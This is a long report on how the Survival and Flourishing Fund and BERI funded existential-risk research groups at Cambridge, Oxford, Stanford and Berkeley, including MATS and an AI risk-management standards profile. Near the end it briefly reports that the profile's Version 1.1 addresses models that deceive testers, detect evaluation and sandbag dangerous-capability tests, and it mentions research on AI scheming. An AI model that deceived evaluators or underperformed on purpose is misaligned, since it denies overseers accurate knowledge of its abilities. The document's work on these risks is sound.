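CSER published regular reports on its work while SFF was supporting it. CSER (2018) counted twelve papers in six months, and its *Six Month Report Nov-April 2019* (2019) also listed a book, *Extremes*. Haydn Belfield, who managed CSER's academic projects, said in a speaker's biography that the centre had tripled in size during his five years there. He had advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, among others.

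This is a respectable record for a small centre, but the figures come from CSER and its staff and mostly measure activity. A count of twelve papers doesn't show whether many people read them or whether they changed how a government prepares for a pandemic. Advising governments is closer to CSER's purpose, but a biography can't show whether the officials followed the advice.

Funders had to make their own judgements. The Future of Life Institute was willing to spend $1 million on the next director, and said that CSER could not have recruited someone of Connelly's calibre without this help. The institute knows the field well, but its favourable verdict is not very independent, because Tallinn helped to found both the institute and CSER. The Isaac Newton Trust had less connection with Tallinn, but it exists to support research at Cambridge and did not have to compare CSER with groups elsewhere.

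SFF's evaluators did make that comparison. They last backed CSER by name in the first half of 2021. CSER may not have applied again, so the absence of later recommendations is not evidence that they rejected it. Their next large recommendation for this circle of Cambridge researchers, in 2024, was for a programme that works only on AI.

### The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme

The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme is a joint project of CSER and LCFI. Its researchers study how AI may develop, how it could cause serious harm, and what governments and companies can do about it. Its leader is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director in 2018 and has served as an SFF Recommender. The programme grew out of CSER's work on AI, at a centre that had always divided its attention between AI, pandemics and the environment.

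SFF recommended $280,000 for the programme in 2024, with Tallinn as the funder and the University of Cambridge as the receiving charity. This was almost as much as the five recommendations for CSER combined. The programme had already received a $20,000 Speculation Grant, which left $260,000 to pay.

Surprisingly, a programme with its roots in the study of human extinction owed its grant to the evaluators whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had chosen to consider fairness. SFF attributes $233,000 of the grant to the three Recommenders on the Fairness Track, about a tenth of everything that track recommended, and the other $47,000 to the synthetic mean. The six Recommenders on the Main Track and the three on the Freedom Track allocated nothing.

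The Main Track's recommendation of zero is harder to interpret. Its Recommenders may have expected colleagues to fund the programme, and they had many other AI groups to consider. The split does show that the programme depended on a few advocates. Without the Fairness Track, which SFF introduced that year, it might have received little beyond its Speculation Grant.

Tallinn also supported Belfield in 2024. SFF's Initiative Committee recommended $16,000 to top up a scholarship for his work on the international governance of dangerous technologies. The grant was payable directly to him rather than through Cambridge or BERI.

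CSER is still a Cambridge research centre in 2026. Since 2023 it has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also includes LCFI, the AI programme's other parent centre, and the Centre for Human-inspired AI. SFF's recommendations for 2025 and 2026 include neither CSER nor the programme. The Future of Life Institute's funding for the director's post will last until mid-2028 if it runs for the planned five years.

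## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. It was held back less by a lack of money than by the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it and from 2020 stopped it from hiring staff and raising funds. SFF recommended about $1 million for FHI and its AI governance team in 2020 and 2021. Three-quarters of that was meant for BERI, whose hiring the faculty did not control.

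The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research at the university. FHI helped turn existential risk into an academic subject, and Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. They included teams working on AI governance and biological risks.

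### Friction with the Faculty of Philosophy

Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, warns that his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete. He describes a fast-moving institute inside a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and it struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. An FHI administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

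The faculty may well have had reasons for caution. It was responsible for staff in fields far from philosophy, and FHI preferred to give them contracts of two or three years so that it could let go of those who did not fit. By Sandberg's estimate, about 30 per cent were offered an extension, so the faculty's administrators regularly had to process appointments and departures. Bostrom had a low opinion of such administrators, and in a tribute to FHI's own operations staff he contrasted their calibre with that of "the typical university administrators". If people in the faculty sensed this attitude, it may have made relations worse.

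In October 2018 Open Philanthropy promised FHI the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, £6 million was committed at the start and the rest, up to £7.3 million, depended on hiring. Any limit on hiring therefore also limited FHI's income. Sandberg blames the unspent money on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and on the freezes that followed.

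Bostrom had already complained about the university that year in a poem, where he called Oxford a "big creaky wheel" with a thousand rules. But he also wrote that he stayed because Oxford's inefficiency left hiding places for odd work, and its gowns and traditions protected his colleagues from ridicule.

### The freeze and the grants

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty and gave the main dates. They fit together with the grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list as follows:

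| Date | Events at Oxford | SFF recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising | Second half: $218,000 from SFF's own fund and $30,000 from Tallinn, payable to the university |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves | First half: $495,000 for BERI's work with FHI and $270,000 for the AI governance team, all payable to BERI |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts | None for FHI |
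| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | None for FHI |

Jed McCaleb, who also gave to CHAI, supplied $17,000 of each of the two sums for BERI. Tallinn supplied the rest, $478,000 and $253,000.

The $248,000 for the university was meant for the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at FHI to explore large questions. These were salaried university posts, so a gift to Oxford was the obvious way to support them, but it also meant the freeze could affect the money. SFF planned to distribute the round's money in December 2020, according to its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020). The freeze had probably begun by then.

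The exact start of the hiring freeze is unclear. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around eight places for a second group of scholars, likely to begin in spring 2021. The application deadline was in British Summer Time, so FHI still expected to hire in the spring or summer of 2020. Either the freeze came later that year or the faculty allowed some exceptions. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars in 2021, more than twelve times SFF's $248,000. SFF's money was therefore a modest supplement if the scholars did start, and would not have solved the problem if the freeze kept them out.

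Six months later, SFF's recommendations for FHI all named BERI. FHI may have wanted money it could use without the faculty's approval, or SFF's evaluators may have come to prefer BERI regardless of any freeze. SFF's grants for CHAI also moved from Berkeley to BERI later in 2021, while CHAI was still taking on researchers and students.

The $495,000 was much less than Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million, but FHI could probably do more with each pound of it, because money in a faculty account was of little use for new staff when the faculty would not appoint them.

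### Working for FHI without an Oxford job

The university's hiring freeze applied only to its own payroll, so BERI could still hire someone to help an FHI researcher. BERI's 2021 *Mission* page listed FHI among its collaborators.

Suppose a biosecurity researcher at FHI needed an assistant for six months in 2021. The arrangement could have worked like this:

1. The researcher describes the job to BERI, perhaps suggests a candidate, and gets BERI's usual approval for the expense.
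2. BERI signs a contract with the assistant. An American could join its payroll, while someone in Britain could work as a contractor if the job was independent enough to count as self-employment. Otherwise BERI would have to arrange a British payroll.
3. The FHI researcher guides the work from day to day, while BERI remains legally responsible for the contract.

The assistant could have worked from home, as many people did that year, or may have sat with the rest of FHI. In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, a converted school that it shared with another Oxford institute and several non-profits. People who did not work for the university were therefore already in the building, and its lunch room was meant to get them talking to one another. As at Berkeley, the assistant would still have needed permission for a desk and a network account.

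Employment through BERI could be nearly as good as a university job for writing code, editing a report or searching the literature, but it was much less useful for building a career at Oxford. An assistant employed by BERI could not normally supervise doctoral students, lead a grant application through the university or present themselves as Oxford staff. A contract with a Californian charity also does not bring the right to work in Britain, so a foreign researcher without a suitable visa would have had to help from abroad.

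BERI also could not extend an Oxford contract. It could hire a researcher whose university post had ended, but that would leave FHI with fewer staff and give the faculty less reason to keep it open. Once the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, BERI could have helped people continue their research, but they would no longer have been a university institute.

The Future of Humanity Foundation, a separate British charity, was another possible source of outside help for FHI. It was incorporated on 25 March 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document Future of Humanity Foundation*. Supporting FHI was one of its stated purposes, and McCaleb gave it $10,000 through SFF that year. A British charity could employ people in Britain more easily than BERI could. The foundation remained small. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* records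 an income of £270,351 for the year to March 2022 and spending of £72,821 on FHI and any other projects combined.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its AI governance team. The team studied how governments, companies and international bodies could manage AI, on the view that even a technically safe system could do harm if people used it badly. It grew into FHI's largest team and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg writes that it left the university in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration.

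Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director that year. In GovAI's annual report, he writes that the departure took several months. The team found a fiscal sponsor in the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. It also reorganised its management, built a new website and raised $3.8 million for the coming years. Garfinkel says the move gave GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and planning new programmes. It could now consider running an annual conference and offering research prizes.

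The receiving charities on SFF's list show how GovAI became independent:

| Round | Receiving charity | Recommended | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | BERI | $270,000 | – |
| 2021, second half | Centre for Effective Altruism | $591,000 | – |
| 2023, first half | Effective Ventures Foundation | $116,000 | – |
| 2023, second half | Effective Ventures Foundation | $5,000 | – |
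| 2025 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. | $60,000 | $696,000 |
| 2026 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. | $552,000 | $274,000 |

Tallinn was to provide all of this except McCaleb's $17,000. The first recommendation still described GovAI as part of FHI, so BERI may have held money for the team to use while it arranged to leave FHI. Six months later GovAI no longer needed BERI for this. Effective Ventures was the later name of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, so GovAI kept the same kind of host until it had a charity of its own.

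If the $591,000 was part of the $3.8 million, Tallinn supplied about 16 per cent of the money GovAI raised for its new start. Open Philanthropy and three other donors also contributed.

GovAI kept publishing during the move. Its work that year included a survey of 524 machine learning researchers about the ethics and governance of AI, and a study of early attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control. These publications are weak evidence that independence made GovAI more productive, since the team must have begun much of the research at Oxford. GovAI was still winning SFF recommendations in 2026, two years after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, which is stronger evidence.

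Leaving was easier for GovAI than it would have been for many academic groups because it had several donors, an established reputation and research that required no laboratory. It had gained some of that reputation at Oxford, and Garfinkel thanked both FHI and the university for "an excellent initial home". But when GovAI left, FHI lost its largest team at a time when it could not hire replacements.

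### Did going around the university do harm?

People from FHI and GovAI mostly thought the danger came from the faculty's rules and that the solution was to be free of them. Garfinkel's account of GovAI's new flexibility is the clearest example. One FHI member told Sandberg that shielding the right people, in the right culture, from outside constraints could be "enabling". On this view, BERI's support let useful work continue that the faculty would otherwise have stopped.

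GovAI's survival supports this, although most of the credit belongs to its decision to leave and to the donors who paid for it. The case is weaker for the rest of FHI. The $495,000 could have paid several assistants for a year or two, and their work may have been valuable. But FHI kept losing lead researchers and most of its promising junior staff, so outside help at best slowed its decline.

Bypassing a university may leave both sides with less reason to repair their relationship. If BERI employs the new staff, the university has people in its institute whom it did not choose, and it receives no indirect costs in return. The institute can also put off a difficult conversation about hiring because it has another way to get the work done. The faculty, in turn, has less to lose if it later closes the institute.

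Sandberg comes closest to this view. In his list of FHI's failures, he writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics" to form a stable relationship with the faculty. FHI also made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would receive its messages. He still thinks a future institute should protect eccentric researchers from university bureaucracy, but he tells its founders not to ignore institutional politics.

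His criticism is about neglecting the faculty, and he does not blame BERI for that. SFF's grants to BERI are also unlikely to have been the original cause, because FHI was already complaining about Oxford's rules in 2018 and the faculty had imposed its freeze before SFF recommended the $495,000 in 2021. BERI's support could still have worsened the dispute afterwards, but showing this would require evidence that the faculty knew about BERI's staff and objected to them. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report on a news site for philosophers, attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty and quotes FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's history to explain them. Both the statement and the history come from FHI's side and may leave out other reasons the faculty had.

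Sandberg's explanation is more convincing. FHI depended on the faculty for its contracts and its place in the university, and it let that relationship deteriorate. Outside money could reduce the effects for a while, which helped but perhaps also made the problem seem less urgent than it was.

An Oxford research group can use BERI and remain part of the university. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has received support through both. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $35,000 for the initiative's research activities, and in 2025, a year after FHI closed, SFF recommended $311,000 for the initiative through the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund.

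## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the MATS programme

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, began in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Until 2024 it had no legal existence of its own, and BERI took in much of its money and employed its staff. It is now an independent charity with a far larger budget than SERI ever had. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists six sets of recommendations for the two groups, which follow the programme out of the university:

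| Round | Project | Receiving charity | From Tallinn | From McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second half | SERI | Stanford University | $69,000 | $56,000 |
| 2021, first half | BERI-SERI collaboration | BERI | $333,000 | $14,000 |
| 2023, second half | MATS | BERI | $345,000 | – |
| 2023, second half | MATS London | BERI | $97,000 | – |
| 2024 | MATS | MATS Research, Inc. | $639,000 | – |
| 2025 | MATS | MATS Research, Inc. | $289,000 | – |

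The total is $1.84 million. Stanford received 7 per cent of it, BERI 43 per cent and MATS's own charity the other half.

### A course on human extinction

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he would like to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had just accepted a job at Stanford after 30 years of work on climate change, agreed at once. The course covered climate change, nuclear war, plagues and uncontrollable AI. By May 2020 it was in its second year and had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

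Luby and Edwards launched SERI that month and led it together. It was based at Stanford's institute for international studies, but students had a large part in it from the start. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student effective altruism group, helped design a summer programme that paid undergraduates $7,500 each to do a research project with a mentor. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund between 10 and 20 projects. The applicants wrote most often about climate change, and also about nuclear policy and bioengineering, although SERI later became best known for a training programme for AI researchers.

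SFF's first recommendation, $125,000 from Tallinn and McCaleb together, went to Stanford. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) records a grant soon afterwards, in January 2021, of $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support.

### Why the next recommendation went to BERI

Six months after recommending money for SERI through Stanford, SFF recommended $347,000 for it through BERI. SFF gives no reason for the change. It was still willing to fund work through universities, because in the same round it recommended paying for Critch's work at CHAI through Berkeley's fundraising charity. Stanford was also able to take gifts for SERI.

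The idea of paying BERI for SERI's work probably came from SERI or BERI, because two separate funders began doing so within the same few months. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 in May 2021 for the stipends of SERI's summer fellows, although Open Philanthropy had already given SERI $1.5 million, partly for student fellowships. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $400,000 for that summer's fellowships.

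As with CHAI's interns, payment through BERI was probably most useful for students from other universities. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's 2025 page, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, the fellowship is "currently only open to Stanford students", which suggests that it once took others. If it did so in 2021, it would have been simpler to pay them through BERI.

BERI's fundraising may also have played a part. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended money for BERI's work with SERI, the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, so BERI may have applied for funding for several collaborations at once, which would explain the timing.

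SERI continued to receive funding through Stanford, including a later gift of $630,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support. Most likely, Stanford held SERI's general budget and BERI handled payments that were slow or difficult for the university.

As a side effect, SFF's support became harder to see. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* credits SFF with $125,000 up to June 2022. That figure covers the money paid to Stanford but omits the money recommended through BERI, which was almost three-quarters of SFF's total for SERI.

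### A Stanford programme in Berkeley

MATS originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Two of the first MATS organisers, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, had already worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, according to the ARM Fund, a grantmaker for work on AI risk that helped pay for the second round of MATS.

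They began with a trial in the autumn of 2021. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced it after six weeks. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored every trainee. As a final exercise, each trainee wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of alignment research. The organisers expected to publish 10 to 15 of these, so the trial probably had about that many trainees.

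Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, advertised a much more ambitious second round, with six mentors and three stages:

1. For four weeks, trainees spent about ten hours a week reading and discussing one research agenda from home.
2. In a two-week "research sprint", each trainee worked with a mentor to see whether they suited each other.
3. Those who did well moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research.

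A trainee earned $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the third, with housing, office space and other expenses on top.

The organisers thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource in the field. Each mentor therefore set the application questions, and the organisers would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They also chose mentors with very different research agendas, so that the whole effort would not fail if one idea did. One reader objected that a student who did badly in the sprint could lose most of a summer, which might put off able people who dislike risk. The reader suggested shorter spells with several mentors, as new doctoral students do with laboratories. The criticism was fair, because the programme hoped to help people held back by "low risk tolerance" and insecure finances.

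By the autumn of 2022 MATS had at least 17 mentors for its next round, many of them from AI companies and independent research groups. The programme took applicants from anywhere and met in Berkeley, across San Francisco Bay from Stanford. MATS benefited from Stanford's reputation and its organisers' experience at SERI, but by then it could have left the university without changing its location or most of its mentors.

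### What BERI did for MATS

BERI was already handling SERI's stipends when MATS began, so the organisers did not have to find a fiscal sponsor or set up a charity before they could spend a grant. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for the first programme. Over the next two years it increased its support rapidly:

| Open Philanthropy's grants for | Paid to BERI | Paid to AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|
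| First programme | $195,000 | – |
| Second cohort | $1,008,127 | – |
| Third cohort | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth cohort | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| MATS, November 2023 | $2,641,368 | – |

BERI received $6.32 million of this, and AI Safety Support, another non-profit in the field, received $2.78 million. Tallinn's two recommendations for MATS through BERI came to $442,000, which was useful to the programme but did not determine whether it existed.

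The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was the legal employer, so people hired for jobs that MATS advertised in this period were to become BERI employees or contractors. BERI could also pay stipends and sign agreements, which MATS could not do in its own name. But BERI cannot have done much of the daily work. It had one core staff member until 2023, when it hired a second, and soon afterwards it was collaborating with 37 university groups. MATS's own operations staff looked after the offices and the trainees' housing.

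Foreign trainees in 2022 were to enter the United States on B-1 visas, which cover short business visits and need no petition from an employer. Stanford therefore did not have to appoint them, and BERI did not have to hire them. A researcher who wanted to stay and take a job would have needed a different visa.

The grants for the third and fourth cohorts show that another sponsor could replace BERI once MATS was running. For the third, Good Ventures records a grant to BERI of just over $2 million, and Open Philanthropy paid AI Safety Support another $1.5 million. For the fourth, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1.24 million and BERI about a third as much. BERI's main advantage came earlier, in late 2021 and the spring of 2022, when MATS grew in about six months from a trial with one mentor to a million-dollar second cohort funded by Open Philanthropy.

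MATS also needed a place in London for trainees to continue their research. Open Philanthropy first gave $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for office space and operations there. In 2023 SFF recommended the $97,000 for MATS London Ltd, a British company, with BERI, a Californian charity, to receive the money on its behalf. MATS now has a British subsidiary for this work.

### A charity of its own

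Open Philanthropy made its last listed grants to BERI for MATS in November 2023. Good Ventures describes them as support for BERI's collaboration with AI Safety Support and does not mention SERI. By then the programme had changed its name slightly, to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and had expanded to cover AI governance. SFF still called it the SERI programme that autumn, so the separation from Stanford was probably gradual.

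MATS Research became independent of BERI at the start of 2024. Its leaders, whom MATS names as co-founders, were Ryan Kidd, a physicist who had done alignment research for SERI, and Christian Smith. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI paid the new charity $1.5 million in the first half of 2024 and $450,000 in March 2025. The first payment was only $1,000, perhaps to check the bank details, and $499,000 followed four days later. These were most likely donations that BERI was still holding for MATS. BERI owned the money but seems to have transferred it without difficulty.

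MATS's accounts also show a payment that matches one of SFF's recommendations. The $289,000 for 2025 arrived on 7 July that year through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts SFF's donor-advised fund. The $639,000 for 2024 is harder to trace, because MATS lists no donation of that size and none under SFF's name for that year. SFF may have deducted an earlier Speculation Grant and sent the rest through another charity. If so, the rest could be the $584,000 that MATS received in late December from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate.

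The cash donations MATS lists for 2025 total about $20.9 million. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in late 2025, supplied 96 per cent, and SFF's $289,000 was a little over 1 per cent. MATS does not appear among SFF's recommendations for the 2026 Main Round. It may not have applied, or an evaluator may have decided that another few hundred thousand dollars would make little difference to an organisation of this size. In August 2026, MATS was advertising for a *Recruiting Lead* to help double its team by filling more than 40 posts a year.

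### What the trainees did next

By the spring of 2026, MATS had trained more than 446 researchers, who had produced over 150 papers, according to the copy of its homepage in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research Program*. Foresight Institute's *MATS Research* lists Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CHAI among the places alumni joined. Others founded organisations such as Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. In one 2023 round, SFF recommended $643,000 for Apollo and $345,000 for MATS.

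Thomas Larsen's career shows how the programme was supposed to work. He took part in two cohorts, in the summer of 2022 and the following winter, and continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for which SFF recommended $288,000 in 2024. In a testimonial that the Longterm Wiki copied from MATS's website, Larsen estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have on his own.

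MATS gathered most of this evidence itself. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reports the most systematic attempt, a survey of alumni of the first four programmes about their careers, to which 46 per cent replied. About 40 per cent of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a doctorate. People whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to reply, so the results may overstate the programme's success.

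The harder problem is MATS's very strict selection. Applicants whose answers to entry questions satisfied a leading researcher already had unusual ability and interest in the subject, and some would have entered the field without help. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative than counting successful alumni. Even so, MATS very likely made some difference. Eight weeks with an established researcher is a rare opportunity for someone with only a first degree, and several of the organisations that hired trainees had also supplied mentors and knew the quality of the trainees' work.

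### What Stanford kept

SERI went back to being mainly an academic initiative. It belongs to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists its activities as conferences, summer fellowships, discussion groups and classes. SERI's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* links to a conference or symposium for every year from 2023 to 2026. CISAC had 164 active applications for the summer 2026 fellowship.

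Stanford lost a claim on a programme that trains people from all over the world. If MATS had stayed, the university would have gained prestige and useful contacts in AI companies, but it would have had to house outside trainees, pay people it had not appointed and let mentors with no Stanford post decide whom to admit. BERI spared both sides from negotiating these arrangements. This was good for MATS, which could grow as fast as its donors allowed. Stanford never had to decide whether it wanted such a programme, so it is impossible to say whether it would have refused.

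MATS's departure harmed SERI much less than GovAI's harmed the Future of Humanity Institute, because MATS had always been separate from the teaching and research that Luby and Edwards set up. But SERI lost energetic organisers, and Tallinn's support did not last. SFF has recommended nothing for SERI by name since 2021. In 2024 its Initiative Committee did recommend $400,000 from Tallinn for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work, payable directly to Stanford.

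## The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research centre on the same Berkeley campus as CHAI. Its collaboration with BERI has worked on standards for managing the risks of AI, and its main product is a detailed guide for companies that build large AI models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $720,000 from Tallinn for the collaboration in three grants, all payable to BERI. The guide lists its funders, so the money is easier to connect to a result here than at Cambridge or Oxford, but it is much harder to show that the guide has changed what any company does.

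### Why a cybersecurity centre wrote AI standards

Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes CLTC as a hub that helps people and organisations deal with future information security problems. CLTC did not begin as an existential risk group. Its AI Security Initiative studies how AI affects international security, for example through automated cyberattacks, disinformation and new forms of warfare.

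The opening for work on standards came when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was developing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Before NIST published the first version in January 2023, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) offered it text on catastrophic risks in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. NIST had seemed open to covering these risks, but it wanted practical instructions instead of general principles and had limited resources for writing them. The Berkeley team therefore wrote short, self-contained pieces that NIST could copy into the framework.

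NIST can't force a company to follow its framework. The team hoped that insurers and courts would come to treat following it as a sign of reasonable care, and that regulators might later make parts of it compulsory. By December 2023, in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the team was openly calling for mandatory standards and for regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them.

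This was a sensible plan for a small group, because a few paragraphs in a widely used standard can affect many companies. But it made the team's success depend on decisions by NIST, lawmakers and the companies.

### How the guide works

In NIST's vocabulary, a "profile" adapts a general framework to one industry or technology. The Berkeley guide is a profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that learn from broad data and can then do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, wrote it mainly for the developers of the largest models. It keeps the framework's four functions:

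- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what.
- **Map** covers finding the risks of a particular model.
- **Measure** covers testing the model.
- **Manage** covers deciding what to do about the risks.

NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories. The Profile goes through them in order, with advice on general-purpose models and further reading for each. It would be a lot for any company to adopt at once, so Barrett and colleagues chose nine steps as the minimum. These include deciding in advance which risks would be unacceptable and having testers attack the model to look for dangerous abilities.

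Some of the Profile's advice is specific. Under Manage 1.3, which covers responses to the most serious risks, it recommends increasing training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) in steps, for example by no more than three times, and testing after each step, because a larger model may have abilities that its developer didn't expect.

Suppose a company has trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act starts to treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. It now wants to use 10²⁶, ten times as much. It could proceed like this:

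1. Train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and test whether it can, say, help someone plan a cyberattack.
2. If the results stay within the limits the company set beforehand, train another with 9 × 10²⁵ and repeat the tests.
3. Train the full model with 10²⁶ and test it again before release.

The company gets two extra chances to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. If it trains each model from scratch, though, the two intermediate models together need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the final model. Using 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations instead would also respect the threefold limit and take less than half as much computation, but the first model would be so close to the old one that testing it would reveal little.

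The threefold limit is only an example, and the Profile also recommends testing a new model especially heavily after a bigger jump. A company could therefore go straight to 10²⁶ and still claim to have followed the advice. This makes the Profile easier for companies to accept, but an auditor would have trouble showing that a company had broken it.

The Profile gives firmer advice on downloadable models. It tells developers who plan to offer downloads to release the model in stages first, because they cannot withdraw it once other people have copies.

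### From the first paper to Version 1.1

The 2022 paper included a proposal for the Profile, with sample guidance. The team then posted drafts online, held virtual workshops and interviewed experts, including some from organisations that develop large models. It published Version 1.0 in November 2023 and Version 1.1 in January 2025. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, a notice from CITRIS, a research institute whose policy lab took part, calls Version 1.1 the "first annual update", though it came 14 months after Version 1.0.

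Much of the new material in Version 1.1 concerns models that might mislead their testers. It includes more on deception, on models that recognise when they are being tested, and on "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on tests for dangerous abilities. The team also added a short introductory guide and a separate document that matches the advice to other rules, including the EU's AI Act and an international standard on AI risk.

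On 20 January 2025 the US government rescinded Executive Order 14110, which the team had used to define the most powerful models. Because the Profile was also linked to other rules, it could still help a company comply with European law or follow NIST's voluntary framework.

Version 1.1 has little practical advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. The team left this for a later version because they thought the technology was too new. That was reasonable in January 2025, but it shows how much the Profile depends on regular updates.

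### Has anyone used it?

A citation shows that someone knows about the Profile. The Profile has been used if a standards body has adopted some of its text, a government has based a rule on it, or a developer has changed a test or a training plan because of it. Most of the evidence does not show that any of these has happened.

NIST is the most likely user. When it asked for comments on its work under Executive Order 14110, UC Berkeley researchers offered Version 1.0 as a resource for its planned guide to generative AI, but that doesn't show whether NIST used it. The clearest borrowing was by the Berkeley team, which copied actions from the generative AI profile NIST published in July 2024 into Version 1.1.

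The 2022 paper contains a better hint. Its revised version, from February 2023, has a note for readers "referred to this document as an informative reference" for two parts of NIST's framework, with directions to a scale for rating how much harm an AI system could do. The team evidently expected NIST to send readers to the paper, and NIST may well have done so. Even then, NIST would have been recommending the paper as further reading, which is closer to citing it than adopting it.

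Team members also have contact with other standards bodies. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative, and her biography from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists her as a member of an expert group on AI risk at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. She also belongs to a working group on AI governance at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards. These positions gave her a chance to promote the Profile's ideas, but membership alone doesn't show that either group adopted them.

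It is unclear whether any AI company has used the Profile to make a real decision. The team published a "retrospective test" that applied draft guidance to models other organisations had already built. This can reveal unclear instructions, but the developers had already made their decisions. Companies that behave as the Profile recommends are not necessarily using it, because the team took many of its recommendations from what companies were already doing. For example, the team drew on OpenAI's 2019 list of ways people might misuse one of its early language models, and cites Anthropic's policy on testing models as they grow.

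The Profile is careful work and probably helped some of the people writing rules for AI. But the evidence for its influence is weak, and nearly all of it comes from the team itself.

### Who paid, and who worked for whom

Barrett and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and SFF for funding the Profile but don't say how much each contributed. Tallinn's money cannot have started the project, because SFF first recommended a grant for the BERI-CLTC collaboration in the first half of 2023, about a year after the team published its first paper. It more likely helped the team finish Version 1.0 and write Version 1.1.

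A third funder, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, supported closely related research. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest how developers and governments could decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set such limits. All five of the paper's authors also worked on the Profile at Berkeley, and they thank the Washington centre's grants programme for supporting their continuing work on the subject.

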